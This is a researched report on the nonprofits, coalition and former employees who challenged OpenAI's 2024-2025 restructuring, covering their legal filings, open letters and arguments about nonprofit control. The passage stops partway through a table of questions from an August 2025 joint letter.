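# Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) and the other critics of OpenAI's restructuring

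## What did OpenAI want to change, and who objected?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity in 2015, and a nonprofit board has had legal control of its business for most of the time since. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. Over the next ten months, a few small advocacy groups, a coalition of California nonprofits and some former OpenAI employees tried to stop the change or alter its terms. One of the groups was Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit that was less than a year old at the time of the proposal. OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, in a form quite different from its original proposal.

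### The structure OpenAI built in 2019

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research lab. Its articles of incorporation give it the charitable purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, which OpenAI usually calls its mission. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donations funded the lab at first but ran short. OpenAI (2024) reports that they brought in $137 million in cash. By 2019, OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion.

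In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company underneath the nonprofit, to take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the new company's operating agreement, which put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their original stake, and anything beyond that was to go to the nonprofit. On these terms OpenAI raised just over $100 million in its first round and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

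Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring, lists the remaining safeguards, drawn from OpenAI's statements. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft's license would not cover it.

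The most important safeguard in the later dispute was nonprofit control, meaning the board's legal power to direct the business and not merely own part of it. In November 2023 the board used that power directly by dismissing Altman, but he was back within days. The board's control was legally real, but it looks much weaker as a practical check on the company.

### The December 2024 proposal

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law. A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary shares, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI would name its existing mission as that benefit.

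The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". In exchange for giving up control, the nonprofit would receive shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and it would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI did not say how large the stake would be. Tyler Whitmer, the litigator who founded LASST, said in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast episode recorded in November 2025, that he had understood the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder with no other connection to the business. According to the episode's summary, the stake originally proposed was roughly 10 to 20%. Whitmer had also noticed that the list of charitable fields did not mention AI safety.

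OpenAI's case for the change was mostly about money. Large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Investors wanted to back OpenAI too, it wrote, but at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This was understandable, since investors in the 2019 company had accepted a cap on their returns and a board whose first duty was not to them, while rivals could offer ordinary shares. OpenAI added that its existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and that it left the nonprofit with little to do except control the company. It argued that as a shareholder in a successful public benefit corporation, the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history.

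There is good evidence that investors were pressing OpenAI to restructure. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to secure the full $40 billion of a funding round led by SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. This shows that investors preferred the new terms, but not that the mission would do better under them. The December announcement gave little reason to think it would, and did not explain what would happen to profits above the old cap or who would own AGI.

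The critics doubted the PBC form because of two features of Delaware law. First, a PBC's directors may "balance" the charitable purpose against profit and must take profit into account, whereas a nonprofit's directors must put that purpose first even if the business never makes money. Second, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and 80,000 Hours notes that those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. Shareholders have little reason to sue directors for favoring profit. A speaker on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, observed that no PBC had ever been held to account in this way for neglecting its public benefit.

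### Why two attorneys general could stop it

An ordinary company can reorganize itself without a state official's approval, but a charity has less freedom because it holds its property for a stated purpose and for people who have no seat on its board. In Delaware, as Whitmer explained to 80,000 Hours, a charity's directors owe a special fiduciary duty (a duty of loyalty that courts will enforce) to the people the charity exists to benefit. When those people are the general public, the attorney general is responsible for enforcing that duty.

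OpenAI had incorporated its nonprofit in Delaware, which gave that state's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, authority over it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had similar authority there, where he oversees charities and how they use their assets. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed approval from both. Not for Private Gain cited Delaware case law to argue that they had firm grounds to refuse, because a charity has no legal power to do something that clearly threatens its purpose, even if directors with no personal interest have approved it.

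Bonta and Jennings also had broader authority than they would over most charities. Because the nonprofit managed the business, they could in effect supervise both. The December plan would have ended the nonprofit's management of the business and left the two officials overseeing a large grantmaker. OpenAI was therefore asking them to agree to a sharp reduction in their own power over one of the world's leading AI companies.

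Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, argues that state attorneys general lack the resources and the political will to police companies like OpenAI. He would prefer a federal charter for the leading labs. If he is right about the resources, outside groups had an opportunity to supply the officials with legal research and public support.

The critics had few other options. To sue, a person needs standing, which roughly means a legal injury of one's own, and a member of the public who believes a charity has betrayed its purpose usually has no such injury. OpenAI's intended beneficiary was the whole of humanity, and in such cases the law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. The critics could write to Attorneys General Bonta and Jennings or try to turn public opinion. They could also offer a judge an amicus brief, a legal argument from someone who is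 not a party to the case, but only if someone else had already sued.

Elon Musk had left OpenAI years before and now ran a competitor, xAI. According to The News International, which drew on Reuters, he sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2024, alleging that they had broken contractual promises by putting profit ahead of the public good. OpenAI replied that Musk had once favored a for-profit company and had left after failing to get a majority stake and full control. Meta, another competitor, wrote to Bonta urging him to block the conversion.

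The nonprofits were in the awkward position of wanting something that OpenAI's commercial rivals also wanted. OpenAI later asked publicly whether such rivals were backing Encode, one of the groups described below. Encode denied that Musk funded it (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*).

### The critics

Whitmer founded LASST in 2024 after more than fifteen years as a commercial litigator, including time as a partner at a major trial firm. LASST is a New York charity that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, mainly through the courts. It tracks AI cases, requests public records and files amicus briefs, including in litigation over the origins of COVID. It also examined xAI's corporate filings and found that the company was no longer a public benefit corporation, contrary to what xAI had told at least one court. A front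 for Musk would be unlikely to do this. Tech Policy Press also lists a senior counsel at LASST who came from the Federal Trade Commission.

Encode is older and works mainly on legislation. Sneha Revanur started it in July 2020, when she was 15. It had only three full-time employees in October 2025 and listed ten people on its team page in August 2026. It sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on safety disclosures by the leading AI developers, and campaigned against attempts in Congress to block state AI laws. Encode names the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Archewell Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among its funders. It refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives of frontier AI companies, though it has accepted donations from those companies' rank-and-file staff. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, became the public face of its dispute with OpenAI.

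The Midas Project is a watchdog that monitors AI companies and campaigns against those it thinks are cutting corners. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, came from animal-welfare organizations. He introduced the group in June 2024 in *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024), along with its first campaign, which targeted the coding startup Cognition. Later that year he was still its only full-time employee, and the group had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants. He told a prospective funder that most of its money came from individuals and that some institutions found such adversarial work hard to support. Its best-known publication on OpenAI is an archive it released jointly with the Tech Oversight Project, which announced it in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

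EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of established California institutions led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. It was active before it had a name, and Encode (2025) still called it "newly-named" in August of that year. According to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the groups behind its April 2025 petition to Bonta included The California Endowment, the Omidyar Network, the California Teamsters and Color of Change. Few of these are AI organizations, and several make grants. The Economic Security Project counted over 50 members in May 2026, while The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports more than 60.

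The former employees had no organization of their own, and some spoke individually. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" within a day of the December announcement, and Jan Leike, who had co-led its research on controlling future AI systems, also criticized the plan, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). Others signed joint letters or an amicus brief in Musk's case. Page Hedley went furthest by leading the Not For Private Gain campaign with Encode and LASST.

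Three of these groups, LASST, Encode and the Midas Project, shared a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants chiefly on behalf of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $278,000 for LASST in its 2024 round and $150,000 in 2025. It recommended $50,000 and $516,000 for Encode in the same years. The Midas Project received a single recommendation, of $31,000, in 2024. In 2026, when Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor, LASST's recommendation rose to about $1 million. All of these grants were for general support, not for work on OpenAI, and a shared funder does not mean that the groups took direction from him. The California coalition mostly drew on funders outside this small circle of donors.

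### Timeline, December 2024 to October 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes its restructuring proposal |
| 29 December 2024 | Encode announces an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit |
| March 2025 | OpenAI closes its funding round with SoftBank |
| April 2025 | The California coalition petitions Bonta; former employees file an amicus brief; Not For Private Gain publishes its open letter |
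| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control |
| 12 May 2025 | Hedley and others send the attorneys general a second letter |
| 18 June 2025 | The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project release The OpenAI Files |
| 4 August 2025 | Not For Private Gain's lead authors, the Midas Project and EyesOnOpenAI publish a joint open letter |
| August 2025 | OpenAI serves subpoenas on Encode and Calvin |
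| 10 October 2025 | Calvin publicly accuses OpenAI of intimidation |
| 28 October 2025 | The attorneys general settle with OpenAI, and OpenAI completes the restructuring |

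## What did LASST do with Encode and former OpenAI employees?

LASST entered the dispute through Encode. On 27 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its plan, Encode asked a federal court in California for permission to file an amicus brief in Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. LASST's founder, Whitmer, signed the papers as Encode's counsel while working at a Los Angeles law firm. Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) does not mention LASST, but LASST reports that it helped write the brief, which is plausible given Whitmer's role.

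### Encode's brief in Musk's lawsuit

Musk wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a trial. Encode supported only one of his four requests, which was to halt the restructuring. It took no side on the other three, which concerned an alleged agreement by investors not to fund OpenAI's competitors, Microsoft's links to OpenAI's board, and deals in which the defendants had a financial interest. Encode also declared that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief, and that nobody besides Encode and its counsel had paid for it. The declaration covers only this brief, but it counts against OpenAI's later suspicion that a rival was behind Encode.

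Before granting a preliminary injunction, a judge has to consider, among other things, whether it would serve the public interest. Encode devoted its brief to this question. It argued that the public has an obvious interest in the safety of advanced AI, citing opinion polls and a statement signed by Altman that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also argued that the restructuring would make AI less safe because the new company's directors would owe the public no legal duty.

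The restructuring would also remove two protections. One was a promise in OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Encode asked how a company that owes its investors a return could legally do that for a competitor. Altman described the other protection in an October 2022 text message that OpenAI later published, writing that the existing structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

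Encode's last argument was that control of OpenAI is a charitable asset that has no fair price. OpenAI warns investors that nobody can know what role money will play once AGI exists. If OpenAI believes this, Encode reasoned, no sum could compensate the nonprofit for giving up its say over how AGI arrives. OpenAI would struggle to dismiss its own claims as alarmist, but a judge who considered them sales talk would have less reason to be persuaded.

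OpenAI and Microsoft withheld consent to the brief, and Law360 lists a Microsoft filing opposing it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers seems to have accepted the brief anyway. The evidence is a forum post, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, whose pseudonymous writer is not a lawyer but links to the court's order.

On 4 March 2025 she denied the injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, so he could not show that he was likely to win. If a trust existed, she wrote, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She offered an expedited trial on that claim in the fall of 2025.

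The judge relied on OpenAI's incorporation papers and on the harm done when tax-deductible donations pay for a charity's conversion into a business. She mentioned neither Encode nor the safety arguments in its brief, so it is hard to see any influence on the ruling, even though the result seems like a partial success for Encode. LASST claims that the brief set off the public campaign against the restructuring, and the events of the next few months make that more plausible.

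### The former employees' brief

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief of their own. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented them. LASST does not list this brief among its projects, and there is no sign that LASST helped write it.

Unlike Encode, the twelve could draw on their own memory of what OpenAI had told its staff. According to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition*, they described a company-wide meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman called the nonprofit's oversight "critical" to putting safety ahead of short-term financial gain. They also alleged that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit people. Their arguments about the law and incentives were close to Encode's. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that they argued shareholders would push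 OpenAI to race against a safer project that the Charter required it to help.

One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, went much further. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quotes his sworn declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity". Markov accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about OpenAI making departing staff sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements. He also called the Charter a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic talent. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution. But he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won.

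Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief on 1 May. She explained in a footnote to *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) that the brief "contains factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues.

The stage of the case explains much of this. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked her to dismiss Musk's claims. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the blog of the former employees' local counsel, points out that on such a motion a court asks only whether the plaintiffs have plausibly alleged something legally actionable. The court assumes at this stage that their factual allegations are true, so further facts from outsiders change nothing. Recollections of meetings are also evidence, and people normally give evidence as witnesses whom the other side can question.

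Encode had filed earlier, when the public interest was one of the questions before the court. Its brief was mostly argument, though it also contained polling figures and Altman's texts, so the contrast is imperfect, and Gonzalez Rogers never compared the two filings. But an amicus brief works well for telling a judge why a ruling matters to people outside the courtroom, while it is a poor way to give testimony.

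Both briefs depended on a lawsuit that the critics did not control. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that in May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, and the judge dismissed them.

### The April 2025 letter

The open letter *Not For Private Gain*, dated 17 April 2025, went directly to the attorneys general, who did not need Musk's lawsuit to act. Its main authors were Whitmer, Sunny Gandhi of Encode, and Hedley, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018. They published it on 23 April and, Fortune reports, also shared it with the nonprofit's board.

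Their argument starts from the premise that building AGI is only one way to pursue OpenAI's mission, not the mission itself. In its Charter, OpenAI says it would consider its mission fulfilled if it helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not for Private Gain also quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". This part of the argument is very strong because all the evidence for it comes from OpenAI and its president.

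The letter then turns to the claim that nonprofit control serves the mission. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that the structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission". The letter also cites a reply that Brockman posted online in 2019, when someone asked why OpenAI had not become a public benefit corporation. He answered that OpenAI needed custom rules, including a duty to the Charter and full control for the nonprofit. OpenAI had therefore already considered the form it was now proposing and explained why it was not enough.

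The third step is a more careful version of Encode's point about price. A rich foundation could try to buy influence over AGI, but it could not in practice buy as much as the nonprofit already had. The example cited was a 2002 Pennsylvania case about a charitable trust that wanted to sell its controlling interest in the Hershey food company. The state's attorney general sued to stop the sale, and the court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. As far as anyone could tell, OpenAI was not offering a premium. Its nonprofit would swap its existing economic interest for shares of similar value and, on this reading, get nothing for control.

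If all this is right, directors who sold control would breach their special duty to the charity's beneficiaries. The letter cited the Delaware case *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) to support this point.

The second step is the weakest. Control can serve the mission only if the board uses it, and the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a reason to doubt that it could. The signatories complained that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give its safety team 20% of its computing power, all while the nonprofit was in control. They addressed this difficulty in a footnote, arguing that a poorly kept commitment should be enforced. That is fair as a legal position, but they were defending a power that nobody had yet shown to be useful in practice.

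The letter listed six safeguards and assessed how the December plan would affect each. In May, some of the same people assessed OpenAI's revised plan against the same list. "By default" means what Delaware law provides unless a company adopts special terms.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
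| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the excess | Yes | Rumored no | No |
| OpenAI commits to a majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a suitable project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

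The signatories wanted Bonta and Jennings to stop the restructuring and preserve these safeguards. They also supplied thirteen questions for OpenAI. One was what had changed between Altman's testimony in May 2023 and September 2024 to turn the safeguards into obstacles. Another was whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring, and what it knew at the time.

They wanted more than to have the plan blocked, because the existing safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove those safeguards. They asked that any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision be removed, and that the board have enough expertise, staff and information to oversee a company valued at $300 billion.

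### Does staying competitive serve the mission?

OpenAI had an answer to much of this in a court filing of 9 April 2025, which the letter quotes. It extended its argument about investors to skilled staff, who could get conventional equity from "every one of OpenAI's significant competitors". The Charter gives this some support, since it says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective and that advocacy alone would not be enough. If the lab fell far behind, the nonprofit's full control of it would do little for humanity.

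The signatories replied that the structure was always meant to put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage, which is true but does not settle how much is too much. They added that OpenAI's argument assumes humanity is better off if OpenAI gets to AGI before its competitors, and it is unclear what could justify that. They also argued that the most important difference between OpenAI and its competitors was its legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. This is a good reply, because OpenAI cannot appeal to its special character while giving up the legal basis for it.

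Their answer about China is less convincing. They suggested that if the aim was for an American company to build AGI before a Chinese one, OpenAI could hand its computing power, staff and intellectual property to another American company or to the government. The Charter includes a similar idea, but it is hard to imagine any board doing this.

The best reply was that OpenAI had not explained why satisfying investors required an end to nonprofit control. Its filing showed that investors insisted on a simpler capital structure and found the profit caps unfamiliar, but those complaints were about how the company divides its profits. Within two weeks, OpenAI itself proposed to drop the caps and keep some form of nonprofit control, which suggests that dropping the caps did not require ending that control.

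### Who signed, and who did what

The letter's website lists 37 signatories (35 individuals and two organizations). Ten of them, including Hedley, had worked at OpenAI. Five of the ten had also joined the twelve-person brief: Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry. In total, seventeen former employees put their names to at least one of the two documents. Lessig and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed the letter. Hinton and Russell had both given statements for the December press release in which Encode (2024) announced its brief. Hinton and two of the economists who signed, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, are Nobel laureates.

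The Tech Oversight Project is one of the two organizations on the list. The Midas Project, its partner on The OpenAI Files two months later, is not on the list, and neither is the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped lead a separate petition to Bonta that same month. They may have disagreed, or perhaps nobody asked them. At this point, the campaign drew mainly on AI researchers, law professors and former employees, and hardly at all on California's established charities.

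Whitmer signed Encode's brief and helped write the letter. Both texts use the *Oberly* case, the stop-and-assist promise and the argument about price, so the letter probably grew out of the brief. The documents don't show which passages Whitmer drafted. Hedley is also a lawyer, and the letter's signatories included Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who had written a book on public benefit corporations.

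There is less evidence about the political work. LASST says it "helped organize" the coalition. Encode had experience with legislative campaigns in California and had already brought Hinton and Russell into the dispute, so it probably did much of the recruiting, but this is an inference.

The former employees gave the letter credibility, and Hedley helped to write it, but it contains almost no inside information. Its evidence comes from public corporate filings, testimony, interviews and press reports. The first-hand accounts were in the brief that the judge refused.

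### OpenAI's reversal and the question of "control"

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its business would "continue to be overseen and controlled by" the nonprofit. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder, and its profit caps would be removed.

LASST says that its work with the coalition helped convince OpenAI to retreat. That may well be true, but the timing doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had several reasons to retreat at that point. The announcement came twelve days after the letter appeared, but also four days after Gonzalez Rogers had allowed several of Musk's main claims to proceed. The California petition was also before Bonta.

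Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin and Dorff answered with a second letter to the attorneys general, dated 12 May and published on 15 May. Vivian Dong, Whitmer's colleague at LASST, also signed it. The five welcomed the change as a possible step in the right direction and asked what OpenAI meant by "control".

They explained that under the existing structure, the nonprofit ran the business through a management company it wholly owned. A controlling shareholder has much less power. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions, but it does not manage the company. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had not decided whether the nonprofit would be able to fire the new company's directors.

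Even the nonprofit's power to fire directors might not help much. The directors might decide that their duty to balance profit against purpose requires them to favor profit. Not for Private Gain points out that if the nonprofit dismissed them, their successors would owe the same duty in the same circumstances and might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general would lose power along with the nonprofit.

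They proposed that OpenAI write into the new company's certificate of incorporation that its directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission, ahead of shareholders' interests. They also proposed two ways to make that duty enforceable. Either the nonprofit would get by contract at least the powers it already had, including the power to fire directors and executives, or the certificate would set up another form of oversight as independent and strong as that of the attorneys general. The existing company's operating agreement, their baseline for the nonprofit's powers, was not public, so the campaign's lawyers were relying on what OpenAI had chosen to publish, even though the campaign included former employees.

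The second letter asked for much less than the first. In April the signatories had wanted the restructuring stopped and all six safeguards preserved. The May letter accepted that a public benefit corporation might be workable and concentrated on the first two safeguards. It mentioned the profit caps and the ownership of AGI only to say that giving these up could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors.

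## How did LASST's aims and methods compare with those of the Midas Project and the California coalition?

LASST and its partners argued about what the law allowed OpenAI's directors to do, and they wanted the charity to keep control of the business. The Midas Project wanted much the same result but worked by collecting evidence of how OpenAI had behaved. The California coalition also relied on legal argument, but mainly to have the charity's wealth valued and placed under independent control.

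### The OpenAI Files and the tax complaint

On 18 June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published The OpenAI Files, an archive of more than 50 pages on OpenAI's governance, leadership and culture. The Tech Oversight Project counts over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, though most of the material was already public. The archive describes how OpenAI used restrictive non-disclosure agreements, threatened employees' vested equity, failed to keep safety commitments and habitually put product launches first. It also describes the potential conflicts of interest of directors who were overseeing the restructuring.

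The OpenAI Files are better understood as a case against OpenAI's leaders, built from evidence that readers can mostly check for themselves. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project called the Files "an archival project" that left readers to draw their own conclusions, according to The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025). But in the launch statement, the head of the Tech Oversight Project said that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members". The two groups also called for OpenAI to keep its profit caps, put its mission first and accept stronger oversight.

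LASST's legal argument concerns what a charity's directors may lawfully give up, so it does not depend on how well those leaders behaved. The Files concern whether the people in charge can be trusted, which would matter even if the restructuring were entirely lawful. Johnston also described the law much more loosely than LASST's lawyers did. He said that OpenAI's structure created "a legal obligation to every reader of this report", but almost none of those readers could have gone to court to enforce it.

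Not For Private Gain had never really settled whether the nonprofit's board would use its control. The Files helped with this question by providing evidence about the directors' outside interests. That evidence can also support the case against nonprofit control, since OpenAI's failures had all happened under it. LASST does not list the Files among its projects.

In July 2025 the Midas Project also filed a complaint about OpenAI with the tax authorities. This was closer to LASST's approach, because it asked officials with legal power over OpenAI to act. The tax authorities were also a sensible choice. The California coalition had already told Bonta that OpenAI was breaking the federal rules for tax-exempt charities, but his office had said in April, when it turned down a request from Musk, that such questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

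### What the California coalition asked for

The coalition first wrote to Bonta on 29 January 2025, almost three months before Not For Private Gain published its letter. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) has 27 signatories, and its main precedent is the conversion of nonprofit health insurers into for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s. When Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary, state officials pressed it to fund two new foundations with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. Another insurer, Health Net, had to set up a third. Nationwide, such conversions produced more than 60 foundations with about $10 billion in total.

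These deals had created some of the signatories. The California Endowment came out of the Blue Cross conversion, and the California Wellness Foundation came out of Health Net's. They knew from experience that a state could let a charity's business become for-profit and still keep its wealth for the public. A skeptic might add that foundations have an interest in the creation of more foundation money, although the coalition did not ask for any of it to go to its own members.

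The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), filed on 9 April and backed by more than fifty groups, asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI, using forensic accounting, and then to sue. The coalition wanted a court to halt the restructuring until the nonprofit's assets, including its right to control OpenAI, had been properly valued. It wanted all of those assets then transferred to charities fully independent of OpenAI, whose boards could pursue OpenAI's original purpose.

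The petition set a minimum value of $97.4 billion, the amount that Musk and other investors had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February. The coalition cited "up to $300 billion" in its press release, but that was the reported value of the whole company, in which investors also had large stakes. The lower figure is easier to defend as a starting point, but it had the drawback of coming from Musk.

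The coalition also thought the nonprofit was already getting a bad deal. Citing press reports, it told Bonta that Microsoft could take up to 75% of profits until it recovered its investment, and then 49% until it reached a cap of $92 billion. In that second stage, the nonprofit would get 2%.

Control mattered to the coalition. Its lawyers accepted that the 2019 restructuring had been technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. They objected that the December plan would give every important decision to directors with no duty to the public. But they had largely given up on the existing board. They thought its failure to remove Altman in 2023 showed that it could no longer protect the charity's assets, so they wanted someone else to hold those assets.

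### OpenAI's answer to the petition

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the coalition's petition on 15 May, ten days after OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Their letter, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), is addressed to Bonta and cites the petition page by page. Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, obtained the letter and published its contents.

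The lawyers mainly argued that the coalition was attacking a plan that no longer existed. Under the revised plan, the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and could remove them at any time, for any reason. The company would also need the nonprofit's consent for changes to the mission or a sale. Since there would be no conversion or change of control, they argued, there was nothing to halt or value, and the relief requested was "not applicable".

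This was a fair answer to part of the petition. It was less fair to count the claim that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control among the coalition's "factual misconceptions". As Obsolete points out, ending that control was OpenAI's public plan on the day the coalition filed.

The lawyers also disputed what the charity owned. They wrote that its assets were "principally" its equity in the for-profit company, whereas the coalition also wanted a price put on the charity's control of that company. They rejected the comparison with health insurers because California has a special statute for health facilities. That is a real difference, but according to the coalition, the legislature passed the statute after several health conversions, which suggests that officials had some power to act without it.

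Whitmer welcomed the news about hiring and firing directors but told Obsolete that it was "a far cry from the direct control" the nonprofit already had. The coalition's leaders were angrier, because OpenAI had claimed that their positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors". Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity complained that OpenAI was "now implying that we are working with Musk". Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing the coalition's members individually to offer a partnership built on trust.

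OpenAI had been courting California's charities for some weeks. In April it had named a commission to advise on its philanthropy, and the members included a former head of The California Endowment. This did nothing to reassure people worried about control, though it might have reassured a group that cared only about charitable spending. *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon Its Nonprofit* quotes one of the critics behind an amicus brief, who wrote that the commission did not address "the fundamental question" of whether the nonprofit would keep legal control.

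### Could money replace control?

Fred Blackwell, who runs the San Francisco Foundation, gave the mildest version of the coalition's position in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. "We are not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit," he said, but he wanted the assets "properly accounted for" and the process to end with an independent entity. Not For Private Gain argued that no price could make up for the loss of control, so a conversion could meet both of Blackwell's conditions and, on its view, still betray the mission.

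Suppose OpenAI had paid $300 billion to independent charities and kept control of AGI. The example is artificial, because OpenAI would be giving away everything its investors thought it was worth, but it shows where the two groups differ.

The $300 billion payment would meet Blackwell's conditions. It would also satisfy nearly everything in the petition, because it is three times the minimum and large enough to include something for control. The charities would still have to pursue safe and beneficial AGI, and they could use the money to fund a rival laboratory. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that Google had committed $75 billion to AI development, apparently for 2025 alone. The payment would cover four years of spending at that rate.

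Not For Private Gain would have to refuse the deal. The charities could fund safety research or build their own models, but they could not order OpenAI to delay a dangerous one. AGI would belong to a company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests, and the attorneys general would no longer supervise it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) still called the restructuring "a major loss for the public," even though the nonprofit's stake was by then worth close to $200 billion.

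Not For Private Gain seems right about the mission. The comparison with health insurers works because a foundation can pay for health care that a nonprofit insurer might once have supported. But if OpenAI builds AGI first, nobody else will be selling the right to decide what happens to it. This argument, however, assumes a board willing to overrule management, and the coalition had good reasons to doubt that OpenAI had one. If the board would never use its power, $300 billion under independent control is clearly better than keeping that power.

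If the nonprofit had kept full legal control, with the same directors and no new money, the safeguards that Not For Private Gain defended would have survived, but so would the arrangement that the coalition was already asking Bonta to end.

### The joint letter of August 2025

In May, Not For Private Gain described itself to Obsolete as "independent of other groups voicing concerns about OpenAI's restructuring". There was already some overlap, since the Tech Oversight Project had signed Not For Private Gain's April letter and an organization called Tech Oversight California had signed the coalition's petition. By 4 August, Not For Private Gain, the Midas Project and the coalition, now called EyesOnOpenAI, were ready to publish an open letter together.

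They addressed it to OpenAI, not to the attorneys general, and wrote as "legal beneficiaries of your charitable mission". According to Al-Sibai's *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*, they accused OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom". They asked seven questions, which the table below paraphrases.

| Question to OpenAI | Who had already raised the issue |
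|---|---|
| Will OpenAI keep its legal duty to put the mission ahead of profit? | Not For Private Gain, the coalition |
| What power will the nonprofit have over the business? | Not For Private Gain, the coalition |
| Do the nonprofit's directors stand to gain financially? | The Midas Project, the coalition |
| Will profits above the investors' caps still go to benefit humanity? | Not For Private Gain, the Midas Project |
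| Will OpenAI commercialize AGI? | Not For Private Gain |
| Will OpenAI keep to its Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safer project close to AGI? | Encode, Not For Private Gain |
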